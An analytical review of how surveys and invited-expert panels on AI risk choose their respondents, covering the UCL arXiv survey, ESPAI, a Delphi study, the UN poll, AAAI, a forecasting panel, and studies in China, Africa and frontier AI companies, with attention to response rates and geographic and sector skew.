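The UCL survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), built its list of researchers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal or conference to accept them. The team chose arXiv to reach researchers outside the leading conferences, and because it is popular with researchers in companies and the public sector. The list draws on papers submitted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language.

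This produced 43,325 papers with 165,226 different authors, more than seven times as many people as on ESPAI's list. The authors included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. The team invited 99,516 of these authors, selected at random, and sent two reminders. The survey was open for a month in summer 2024, offered no payment, and was available only in English.

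In total, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 completed it. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 of the completed surveys, leaving out those without a "yes" on the consent form. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), described the survey as the largest of AI researchers to date.

Respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom, 8% in China and 29% in the European Union. The paper reports that 17%, or 714 people, worked in low- and middle-income countries, including China. That percentage seems to be based on all 4,260 respondents, but only 3,765 gave a country, and the share among them is 19%.

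China and India accounted for 60% of the 714 respondents from low- and middle-income countries. The other 45 countries had about 286 respondents, an average of about six each. Without China, the Global South made up roughly 9 to 11% of the sample, depending on which denominator the paper used for the Chinese figure.

Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI, about 5% said it involved AI only slightly, and 32 people said not at all. Whether these last two groups belong in the survey depends on whom it is meant to represent. A chemist who once used machine learning on her data is an author of an AI paper, but few governments would have her in mind when they ask what AI researchers think.

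Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found authors through Web of Science, a commercial database of academic publications, and surveyed only corresponding authors, the people a paper names as its contacts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the survey received 2,352 responses at a rate of 8%, which implies about 29,000 invitations. Corresponding authors' addresses are easier to find because papers normally print them. But surveying only these authors leaves out co-authors who never act as the contact, and who are probably more often students and other junior researchers.

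O'Donovan and colleagues compare this 8% with their own 7.6% and conclude that inviting every author, rather than just the corresponding one, hardly affected the response rate. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two surveys also used different databases and questionnaires, and these differences could have hidden an effect.

### The dispute over response rates and sampling

In its FAQ, AI Impacts argues that the UCL survey, although 53% larger than ESPAI 2023, used worse methods in most relevant ways. It gives the UCL survey's response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey.

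Both UCL response rates are calculated correctly from the 99,516 people invited. The 7.6% rate is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, following a standard definition that includes partial responses. The 4% rate is based on the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed. A third possible rate, based on the 5,318 people who finished, is 5.3%.

AI Impacts calculates its response rate by dividing the number of people who answered at least one question by the number of working addresses. It compares this with UCL's rate, which is the number of analysed surveys divided by all invitations sent. This makes the gap look larger than it is. The table uses invitations sent as the denominator for every survey.

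| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 20,066 | 10,550 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | Not reported | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (13.8%) | 582 (5.5%) | Not reported |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 502 (4.8%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 582 (5.5%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

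ESPAI did better at every stage where a comparison is possible. Counting only people who finished the survey, its response rate was about two and a half times UCL's, whereas AI Impacts' comparison suggests a ratio of nearly four. The true ratio may be even lower, because UCL's list went back to 2020 and many of its addresses had probably stopped working. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how many emails failed, but if 20% did, 6.7% of the people who received UCL's invitation finished the survey.

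Dreksler and colleagues had a slightly lower completion rate than UCL, even though they paid $50 and drew on ESPAI's list. This makes it doubtful that the type of list explains ESPAI's higher completion rate. The combination of a shorter questionnaire, four reminders and the payment may matter more.

AI Impacts also complains that UCL apparently discarded 20% of the completed surveys. The figure is right (1,058 of 5,318), but O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only responses from people who had consented. It is surprising that so many people completed the survey without clicking "yes" on its consent form. Still, a university team could hardly use their answers, and nothing suggests that it excluded anyone because of their opinions.

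Another objection is that the UCL team chose its own survey population and was not transparent about how. The 2026 paper answers much of this by listing the arXiv categories and dates. It does not explain how the team found email addresses, and it calls the sample both "purposive" and "randomly selected", which are normally opposites. Most likely, the team chose the database and categories by judgement and then picked authors from it at random. ESPAI's organisers also used their judgement in choosing six venues as the leading ones. Their list is easier for an outsider to reconstruct, but not necessarily more representative of the world's AI researchers.

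AI Impacts makes a stronger point when it notes that UCL does not appear to have measured non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in the questions were probably more likely to answer, but they did not compare respondents with non-respondents. Grace and colleagues made that comparison for ESPAI, so readers know that it has too few industry researchers and roughly how large the shortage is. The UCL sample may have a similar shortage, a smaller one or a larger one. This difference between the surveys matters more than their response rates, since a low rate does not in itself bias a result.

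The UCL team's criticisms are mainly about ESPAI's questions, so a better sample would not answer them. The team argues that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. It also notes that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

The two surveys asked different questions, so it is hard to learn anything about sampling by comparing their results. In the UCL survey, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, interprets the survey in the public article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as suggesting that researchers are not concerned about this threat. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5%, as the median ESPAI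 respondent did, and still worry more about misinformation. The two findings are compatible, so neither is evidence that the other survey sampled the wrong people.

### Whether the longer list reduced the skew

If the longer list corrected the geographic skew, the UCL respondents should look more like people who publish AI papers in general. The table compares them with Stanford HAI's count of English-language AI papers from 2024, leaving out papers of unknown origin. The UCL figure for India is estimated from the combined figure for China and India.

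| Where they work | Share of AI papers | Share of UCL respondents |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 8% |
| India | 12% | 2–3% |
| United States | 12% | 25% |
| Europe | 18% | At least 40% |

China and India's shares of the UCL sample are about a quarter of their shares of AI papers, while the shares of the United States and Europe are more than twice their shares of papers. The paper shares are uncertain because Stanford HAI could not assign 39% of papers to a country. The true American and European shares could in principle be as high as those in the UCL sample. But even if every unassigned paper came from other countries, China would still have 18% of the total and India nearly 8%, so both are clearly under-represented. A country's share of papers may also differ from its share of researchers, but the difference would have to be very large to explain a gap of this size.

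The clearest difference between UCL's sample and the one that Dreksler and colleagues drew from ESPAI's list is that UCL's has a smaller share from North America and a larger share from Europe. North America had 45% of Dreksler and colleagues' respondents, whereas the United States had 25% of UCL's, and Canada is unlikely to have made up the difference. Europe had 33% of their respondents and at least 40% of UCL's. Britain's 11% share of UCL's respondents is high, given that all of Europe produces about 18% of AI papers. Researchers in Britain may have been more inclined to answer an email from a British university.

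The UCL survey had more respondents from poorer countries. Dreksler and colleagues had seven in Africa, South America and the Caribbean, while UCL had about 286 in low- and middle-income countries other than China and India, although this group also includes countries in Asia and Europe. That is enough to analyse as a group, but not country by country. However, the Global South without China made up at most 11% of the sample, while South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa alone produce about 16% of AI papers.

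The UCL team chose arXiv to reach more non-academic researchers, but the gain in that group was also small. Researchers in industry and the public sector made up 23% of the UCL survey's respondents, compared with about 20% for Dreksler and colleagues. Industry researchers may well make up a larger share of the arXiv list than of the respondents, since in ESPAI's check they were much less likely to respond.

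O'Donovan and colleagues do not report where the 99,516 invited authors worked, so readers cannot tell how much of the remaining skew comes from coverage error and how much from non-response. The list may have included few people in China, or many who did not reply to an unpaid survey in English from a foreign university. The team would need a different list in the first case, but in the second it could keep the list and change how it approaches people.

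## Panels of invited experts

The organisers of a panel, unlike those of an author survey, decide what makes someone an expert and then look for people who fit. They can include lawyers, economists and officials who have never published an AI paper, and leave out the many authors who have never thought about the question. But the result depends on how the organisers define expertise and whom they know.

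### How selection by invitation works

For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed people who had recently worked on disinformation made with AI. They found 516 candidates by searching Google Scholar, LinkedIn, Mastodon and Bluesky, and by going through the authors cited in their own research. They wrote to 454 of them and invited them to forward the survey to colleagues. Of the 54 people who answered, 49 (91%) worked in Europe or North America and four in Asia or Oceania. None worked in Africa or Latin America, although the questionnaire offered both options.

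The search probably explains some of this. China blocks Google's services, for instance, so an expert there is less likely to keep a Google Scholar profile. But the true share could be close to 91%, since nobody has counted the world's disinformation experts. Readers of an author survey can compare its respondents with the people who publish AI papers, but no similar list of disinformation experts exists. Loth and colleagues call their sample purposive, meaning that they chose people for their knowledge and not to represent a population.

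A response rate is of little use in judging a survey of this kind. Loth and colleagues report a rate of 11.9%, which is 54 respondents divided by 454 people invited. Some of the 54 may have received the survey from a colleague, which would put them in the numerator but not the denominator. Even if all 454 had replied, the results would have described only the people whom three researchers in Frankfurt and Rennes had found.

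Snowball sampling, in which respondents suggest colleagues, tends to carry over the skew of the first invitations. Suppose 80% of a panel's first members work in the West, and everyone nominates somebody from their own part of the world nine times out of ten. The nominees will then be 74% Western (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If they nominate others in the same way, the share will drift towards 50% whether the West's true share of researchers is 30% or 70%, because nominations depend on whom people know.

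Many organisers combine the two methods. Imagining the Digital Future drew on networks around bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the OECD for *Being Human in 2035*, and encouraged invitees to share the invitation. This approach finds people who attend international meetings more easily than it finds, for example, an engineer in Lagos who never goes to them.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

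In a Delphi study, invited experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds they see each other's anonymous answers and may change their own. This should clear up disagreements that come from misunderstanding and leave the real ones. Alon and colleagues reviewed 13 such studies of AI's future from 2014 to 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

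*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI research lab, a think tank or a government AI agency, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the 272 experts, 269 met the job criterion and 231 met the research criterion.

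The team invited 826 people from its own database and from participants' suggestions, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. That rate is higher than ESPAI's 15%, but it applies to only three fifths of the panel. The other 109 people came through professional networks or an open self-nomination form, and the team could not track how many people had seen those invitations.

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. Both fell to about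 12% when participants assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, and five risks stayed above 10%. The panel judged AI users and the general public to be the most exposed, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments.

"Catastrophic" here covers both outcomes that kill more than a million people and financial losses of over $100 billion, so these figures are not comparable with ESPAI's 5% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

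Participants rated only the risks on which they considered themselves expert, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. The ranking therefore compares the judgements of partly different groups, and people who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate question, all participants could pick three main concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but twentieth by severity.

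The way the panel formed could also have raised its estimates, even if every region had been fully represented, because someone who thinks AI risk is overblown is less likely to have spent two years working on it or to volunteer for a survey about it. The published margins of error do not account for this. For example, the 95% interval for the 21.5% estimate, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only chance differences between panels of similar people.

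Of the 211 participants who gave a region, 43.1% were in North America, 36.0% in Europe, 8.1% in Asia, 1.4% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 0.9% (two people) in Africa. Even if the other 61 participants, who did not give a region, all lived outside North America and Europe, those two regions would still account for 61% of the panel.

The panel had 15 people from Oceania and 17 from the whole of Asia. Three of the five core team members have posts at the University of Queensland, and an Australian bank funded the work. The team's contacts are the most likely explanation for Oceania's large share, since Australian institutions supply under 2% of NeurIPS authorships.

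Of the 227 panel members who named a type of employer, 102 worked at universities and 54 at other research organisations. The panel assigned the developers of general-purpose AI a large share of the responsibility for most of the risks, but only nine of the 227 (4.0%) worked at a frontier AI company.

### The United Nations' own poll

International bodies can also poll experts themselves. The UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body did so in 2024 with its "AI Risk Global Pulse Check" and included the results in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It called the poll the most comprehensive global exercise of its kind.

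The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran the poll from 13 to 25 May. It drew up the invitation list from its own networks and the advisory body's, including people who had attended the body's meetings on particular topics. While the poll was open, the office used early respondents and regional networks to find and invite more experts, especially from regions that often have little part in discussions of AI. It received answers from 348 people across 68 countries but does not say how many it invited. For a similar poll on the benefits of AI that August, it invited over 1,000 people and analysed 121 replies.

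The extra invitations seem to have increased African participation. Sixty-seven respondents (19%) were African nationals and 58 lived in Africa, whereas Dreksler and colleagues had one African resident among 582 AI authors. Half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye as well as western Europe. The group's share was 57% by residence, because 38 people from other regions had moved to those countries.

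China supplied only 14 respondents (4%), three fewer than Britain and three more than South Africa, although it produces far more AI papers than either. The UN AI Advisory Body describes the respondents as "a strong, balanced global sample", which is fair if "balanced" means that every region is represented. But their makeup does not match that of the world's AI researchers, and most were not AI researchers in the usual sense. About three quarters reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, while 36% reported technical expertise in training or developing it.

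Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. On a scale from 1 to 5, average concern was 3.98 overall, 4.26 for Africa, 4.07 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 4.00 for Eastern Europe (13 people), 3.93 for the Western group and 3.79 for Asia-Pacific. Weighting the regions differently could have moved the overall average anywhere between 3.79 and 4.26, so a panel with more members from Asia-Pacific and fewer from Africa would have reported somewhat less concern.

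Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about 12 of 14 specific harms. One of the largest gaps was for unintended autonomous actions by AI, a category that includes loss of human control. This gap counts against the view that such fears are a Western preoccupation, although both groups ranked the category near the bottom.

Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, and for ten of them the gap between women and men was larger than the gap between Western and other respondents. Men made up 55% of this panel and 68% of the Delphi panel. Balancing a panel by region alone would therefore leave gender as a considerable source of skew.

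### A professional association and a standing panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used both a panel and a survey for its report on the future of AI research. Its president chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report. Based on their listed institutions, 16 worked in North America, six in Europe, one in South Korea and one in Japan. Thomas Dietterich, one of the 24, had declined to answer ESPAI's questions. A personal invitation from a colleague may reach senior researchers who would ignore or refuse a mass mailing.

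The association also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. AAAI (2025) reports that 53% came from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Asia's share looks low, given that China alone supplied more than two thirds of the submissions to the association's 2026 conference.

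Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% of them (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. That group is only about a third of all 475 respondents. Four fifths of those who answered said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, so the result reflects the views of specialists more than those of the association's members in general.

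Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* conflated the panel with the survey, attributing the criticism in its headline to "a panel of hundreds of artificial intelligence researchers". The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents, who were not chosen for their expertise.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel tracks the views of leading AI scientists, policy researchers and people in industry every month. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, so readers can see whether the experts' views differ.

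The panel's 76 computer scientists include 41 professors, 30 of whom work at top-20 institutions. Of the panel's 76 industry experts, 20 work for leading AI companies, more than twice as many as Saeri and colleagues had from frontier companies. A preference for prestigious universities could itself create a geographic skew, but its direction would depend on the ranking used. A ranking based on reputation would probably favour American universities, while one based on conference papers might favour Chinese ones.

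A panel's results depend a good deal on who its members are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If experts from one region or employer lean one way, replacing some of them could change the average noticeably.

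In one question, the institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its wording after readers objected. Because members were predicting the panel's own opinion, their selection affects both the forecast and the panel's eventual judgment.

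A standing panel can track changes in opinion more clearly than a survey that finds new respondents each time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's overall impact on society in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, by which time expectations had risen (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Such a change reflects changed minds as long as the same members answer, but new recruits and dropouts can confuse the comparison. A panel that was skewed at the start will still be skewed a year later, though changes in its answers may be informative.

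### What a panel's answers can support

The table compares where the members of four of these groups were based. The UN figures are by residence, and for them the first column also includes Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The figure for Asia includes Oceania in the survey by Loth and colleagues and the Pacific in the UN poll.

| Group | Europe and North America | Asia | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean |
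|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, 211 people | 79% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| UN AI Advisory Body, 348 people | 60% | 16% | 17% | 8% |
| AAAI, 475 people | 72% | 20% | At most 8% with Latin America | At most 8% with Africa |
| Loth and colleagues, 54 people | 91% | 7% | None | None |

The UN poll stands out because its organisers kept looking for people from neglected regions. A survey team that writes to every author on a list cannot do this and still claim to have treated everyone alike. Panel organisers make no such claim, so they can set a quota for each region or employer and keep inviting people until they fill it.

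Panels can also collect reasons, which can be valuable whoever gives them. One participant in the Delphi study described formulas that overestimate kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. A government can check this against the medical literature without knowing what share of experts would have mentioned it or whether the participant was typical. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of their panelists' explanations.

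In the UN poll, "71% of experts" means 71% of the 348 people who answered. The figure does not clearly apply to any wider group, because nobody has counted the world's experts on AI risk or agreed on who qualifies as one. Weighting does not help, because it requires knowing each group's share of a defined population. Saeri and colleagues suggest reweighting to make future studies more representative, but this would first require deciding what the panel should look like.

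Surveys that find their experts in different ways can get very different results. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a study of people who work with AI and of the public, 33% of the practitioners viewed AI's long-term impact favourably. The study reports that the Pew Research Center had found 56% among its experts. Different questions or the passage of time, rather than the choice of experts, may explain much of this gap, since the favourable share among the public was also about two fifths lower than Pew's, at 10% against 17%.

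Agreement between panels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some people were involved in more than one. Virginia Dignum and Hiroaki Kitano were members of both the UN advisory body and the association's panel of 24. Saeri and colleagues thank another member of the UN body, Jimena Viveros Álvarez, for taking part in their study, and list a fourth, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, as a co-author. These few people can't have moved the percentages much, but organisers who start from the same networks will tend to find people with similar careers and contacts, even when no one serves on two panels.

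## Studies of researchers in China, the Global South and AI companies

The main surveys and panels reached few people living in China, Africa or Latin America, and few employees of frontier AI companies. Smaller studies have approached these groups directly. Most of their samples are too small or too mixed to show what share of researchers hold a view, but some of the studies explain why people hold it.

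### Surveys in China

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of 1,032 people in China about strong AI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans in every respect. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing and a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran the survey from May to July 2021. They shared the 13 online questions through the messaging service WeChat, presumably in Chinese. Of the respondents, 68% said that strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity.

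Only 14% of respondents were AI scholars and another 15% worked in AI development, about 300 people in total, so the 68% figure does not represent Chinese AI researchers. The share of people in AI who saw an existential risk must have been below 68%, because they were less likely than the other respondents to see one.

The sample also included 63 senior experts whom the organisers invited through four Chinese scientific bodies, and 72% of them saw an existential risk. That percentage matches 44 out of 61 people, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the senior experts may have been no more worried than the rest of the sample.

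The question also did not ask how likely a disaster was. Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably have answered yes, so neither percentage is comparable with ESPAI's median of 5%. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned AI that people could not control, and many also mentioned unemployment and inequality. Even so, 77% wanted strong AI to be developed.

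The most common answer in Zeng and Sun's survey for when strong AI would arrive was 2050. They also report that 89% of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. This covers every possible date, so 89% is the share who expected strong AI to arrive at all. Zeng and Sun compare this figure with an earlier survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which AI researchers gave 2109 as the year by which the chance would reach 90%, and suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI somewhat later. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the 89% is a share of respondents, while Walsh's 90% is a probability that respondents were asked to date.

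Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, misquote an earlier survey, writing that around 90% of its participants expected strong AI only after 2120. Their own survey, in April 2024, covered 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. They wrote the questions in Chinese, recruited participants on online platforms open only to each university's students, and paid each person between 3 and 20 yuan.

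The students were much less worried than the 2021 respondents. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed, and 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. They also ranked AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common answer, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

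The difference between 68% and 17% does not show that Chinese opinion changed between 2021 and 2024. Zeng and Sun asked about AI at least as capable as humans, whereas Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI" and offered a neutral option. Half the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, so many of the others may have been thinking of weaker systems. The samples also differed, and neither consisted mainly of AI researchers.

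Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian country may give the answers they think the state wants. Respondents had to provide a WeChat ID to be paid, which could have made them more cautious. One of the organisers commented on the forum LessWrong, under a version of the article, that the students they met had seemed relaxed about taking part. The problem is probably greatest for political questions, such as whether the Chinese government should regulate AI. Among the students, 85% wanted it to, but polls of American adults have also found large majorities for regulation, so the figure alone is not evidence of self-censorship.

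A third survey asked people in China about the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) describes the survey, an online questionnaire for academia, industry and the public. According to Corvino and Li, 27% supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% supported one on all research into large models. If these were alternative answers to one question, a third of respondents wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among the students. These figures also combine researchers with other people.

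Newer surveys may exist in Chinese, but English-language work on expert opinion does not seem to draw on any from 2025 or 2026. It relies more on public statements and second-hand impressions. For instance, one professor from China told an interviewer that people on the social network Weibo did not believe in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, and that Chinese companies mostly wanted to make money from applications.

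Public statements show what particular scientists are willing to endorse. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing that opposed letting AI systems copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. But a list of signatures can't show what share of researchers agree, because the organisers choose whom to ask and rarely say who refused. A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks a danger is, and those who did not sign may agree, disagree or never have seen the text. Government and party documents are even weaker evidence of researchers' views, since they set out an official position.

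### Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia

The largest relevant dataset is probably the UCL survey of AI authors, which had 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, by sector and by three kinds of attitude, but the paper gives no separate results for this group, so readers cannot tell which risks these researchers worried about most.

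Even a survey limited to one region can draw most of its responses from a single country. For *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, Aryee, Davies and colleagues (2025) collected 156 responses from five countries over about two months. They recruited online through university networks, and most of the team worked at a university in Ghana. Ghana accounted for 57.8% of the responses, Rwanda 17.5%, Namibia 15.6%, Kenya 5.2% and Zambia 3.9%.

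Those percentages correspond to about eight people in Kenya and six in Zambia. Aryee and colleagues say Zambia has a distinct emphasis on computer vision, because two thirds of the answers there listed it as a focus of university courses. They suggest that demand from farming or medicine might explain this. With so few respondents, a few people from one department could have produced the result.

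The survey also provides little evidence about AI researchers or AI risk. The largest age group was 18 to 24, and students rated their involvement in AI courses or research at an average of 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4, which Aryee and colleagues interpret as "occasionally". The questions concerned courses, skills and access to equipment. Respondents named costs, poor infrastructure and weak communication as obstacles to learning about AI, not as risks from the technology.

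Interview studies address the question more directly, although few have taken place in poorer countries. Brown, Larasati and colleagues (2024), in *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, searched Google Scholar for qualitative studies of what AI researchers and developers think about AI's effects. They found 27 published between 2013 and June 2023. Eleven dealt with North America, Europe, Australia and Taiwan, two with the Asia-Pacific region, and two with participants from several parts of the world. The other 12 gave little detail about their participants, but most had recruited in North America and Europe. A further search aimed at underrepresented countries found only four more works.

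In the material from low- and middle-income countries, Brown and colleagues found concern about harm by global companies, the influence of rich countries and wealthy donors, and the exclusion of affected communities from decisions. Practitioners in richer countries talked more about the quality of their tools and legal compliance. In one Australian study, for example, 21 practitioners were more concerned with following existing laws than with wider ethical effects.

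These themes suggest that a questionnaire with a fixed list of technical dangers could miss what some researchers consider most important. But four works are too few to show that researchers in Africa or Latin America generally rank corporate power above loss of control. Brown and colleagues also chose the works for their perspective and accepted essays by individual experts. They searched only in English, so they could easily have missed studies in Spanish, Portuguese or French.

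None of these studies provides usable data on how AI researchers in Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia rank risks. For Africa, the closest substitute is the 2024 UN poll, but most of its respondents were not AI researchers. Polls of the general public cannot replace surveys of researchers, because the two groups may disagree even within the same country. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier.

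### Industry researchers and frontier company staff

In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Similar shares of industry researchers (43%) and academics (47%) said that AI companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train models on text or images.

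*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people emailed. Most of those emailed had written papers for NeurIPS. Others were doctoral students, personal contacts on LinkedIn and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also based. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the average for each group.

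| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |

The averages are based on only 14 people in industry and seven in safety research. With groups this small, a gap between industry and academia of less than about 0.7 points could plausibly be due to chance, and none of the three gaps is larger than 0.3. The safety researchers do differ from the other groups, but Field found most of them through a programme for people who already considered AI safety important. Field did not separate frontier companies from the rest of industry.

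A later study by the same researcher, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), did make that distinction. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The team found 15 interviewees through papers and conference workshops and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations.

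Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They feared that it would speed up other dangers and leave governments too little time to respond. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to such automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

The interviews also suggest reasons for this difference. A former company researcher said people inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Some participants pointed out that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Participants described a culture of scepticism in universities, where talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a researcher's reputation or funding. University researchers may therefore also answer differently in public than in private.

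All seven current company researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves. The seven were not a random sample, and people who volunteer for an hour-long interview about automated AI research probably find the subject more important than their colleagues do. Even in a random sample, the same answer from all seven would be compatible with only 59% of company researchers having colleagues who regularly discuss it.

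An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), had more company respondents. It compared 25 staff of companies trying to build human-level AI with 11 academics and 11 people from civil society. The organisers asked about 50 safety practices, and agreement was high in all three groups. On a scale where 2 meant strong agreement, company staff averaged 1.92 for placing safety restrictions on models and 1.30 for independent audits of company governance. Academics averaged 1.82 and 1.57, but the difference on audits was well within the margin of error. The results show support for precautions among the people the organisers chose, but do not measure how likely those people thought a disaster was.

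These studies give some reason to think that a general industry sample could misrepresent frontier companies, even on whether their staff worry more or less than academics. Company researchers in the UCL survey were less worried about risk than university researchers, but the frontier researchers interviewed in 2025 took drastic scenarios more seriously than the academics did. The questions differed and the frontier group was tiny, so the comparison supports collecting separate data on frontier companies but is too weak to support conclusions about them.

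Staff at Chinese frontier companies are even harder to find in this research. Field and colleagues counted only Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as "frontier AI companies", so their study could not have classed anyone at Alibaba or DeepSeek as frontier staff.

### What staff letters and public statements can show

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. It warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. No survey of frontier staff has reached nearly as many people, but the letter did not record how large the signatories thought the risk was. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one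 policy expert who had talked to many signatories told Fortune they did not want a pause.

The signatories were also unrepresentative of researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the GitHub user akrolsmir, contains an unofficial copy of the list, which had 1,134 entries on 28 July, some of them anonymous. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The named signatories include recruiters and sales staff as well as chief scientists. Dividing the signatures by the number of employees would not help much, because Google's parent company, for example, has nearly 200,000 employees (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), most of whom do not work on frontier models.

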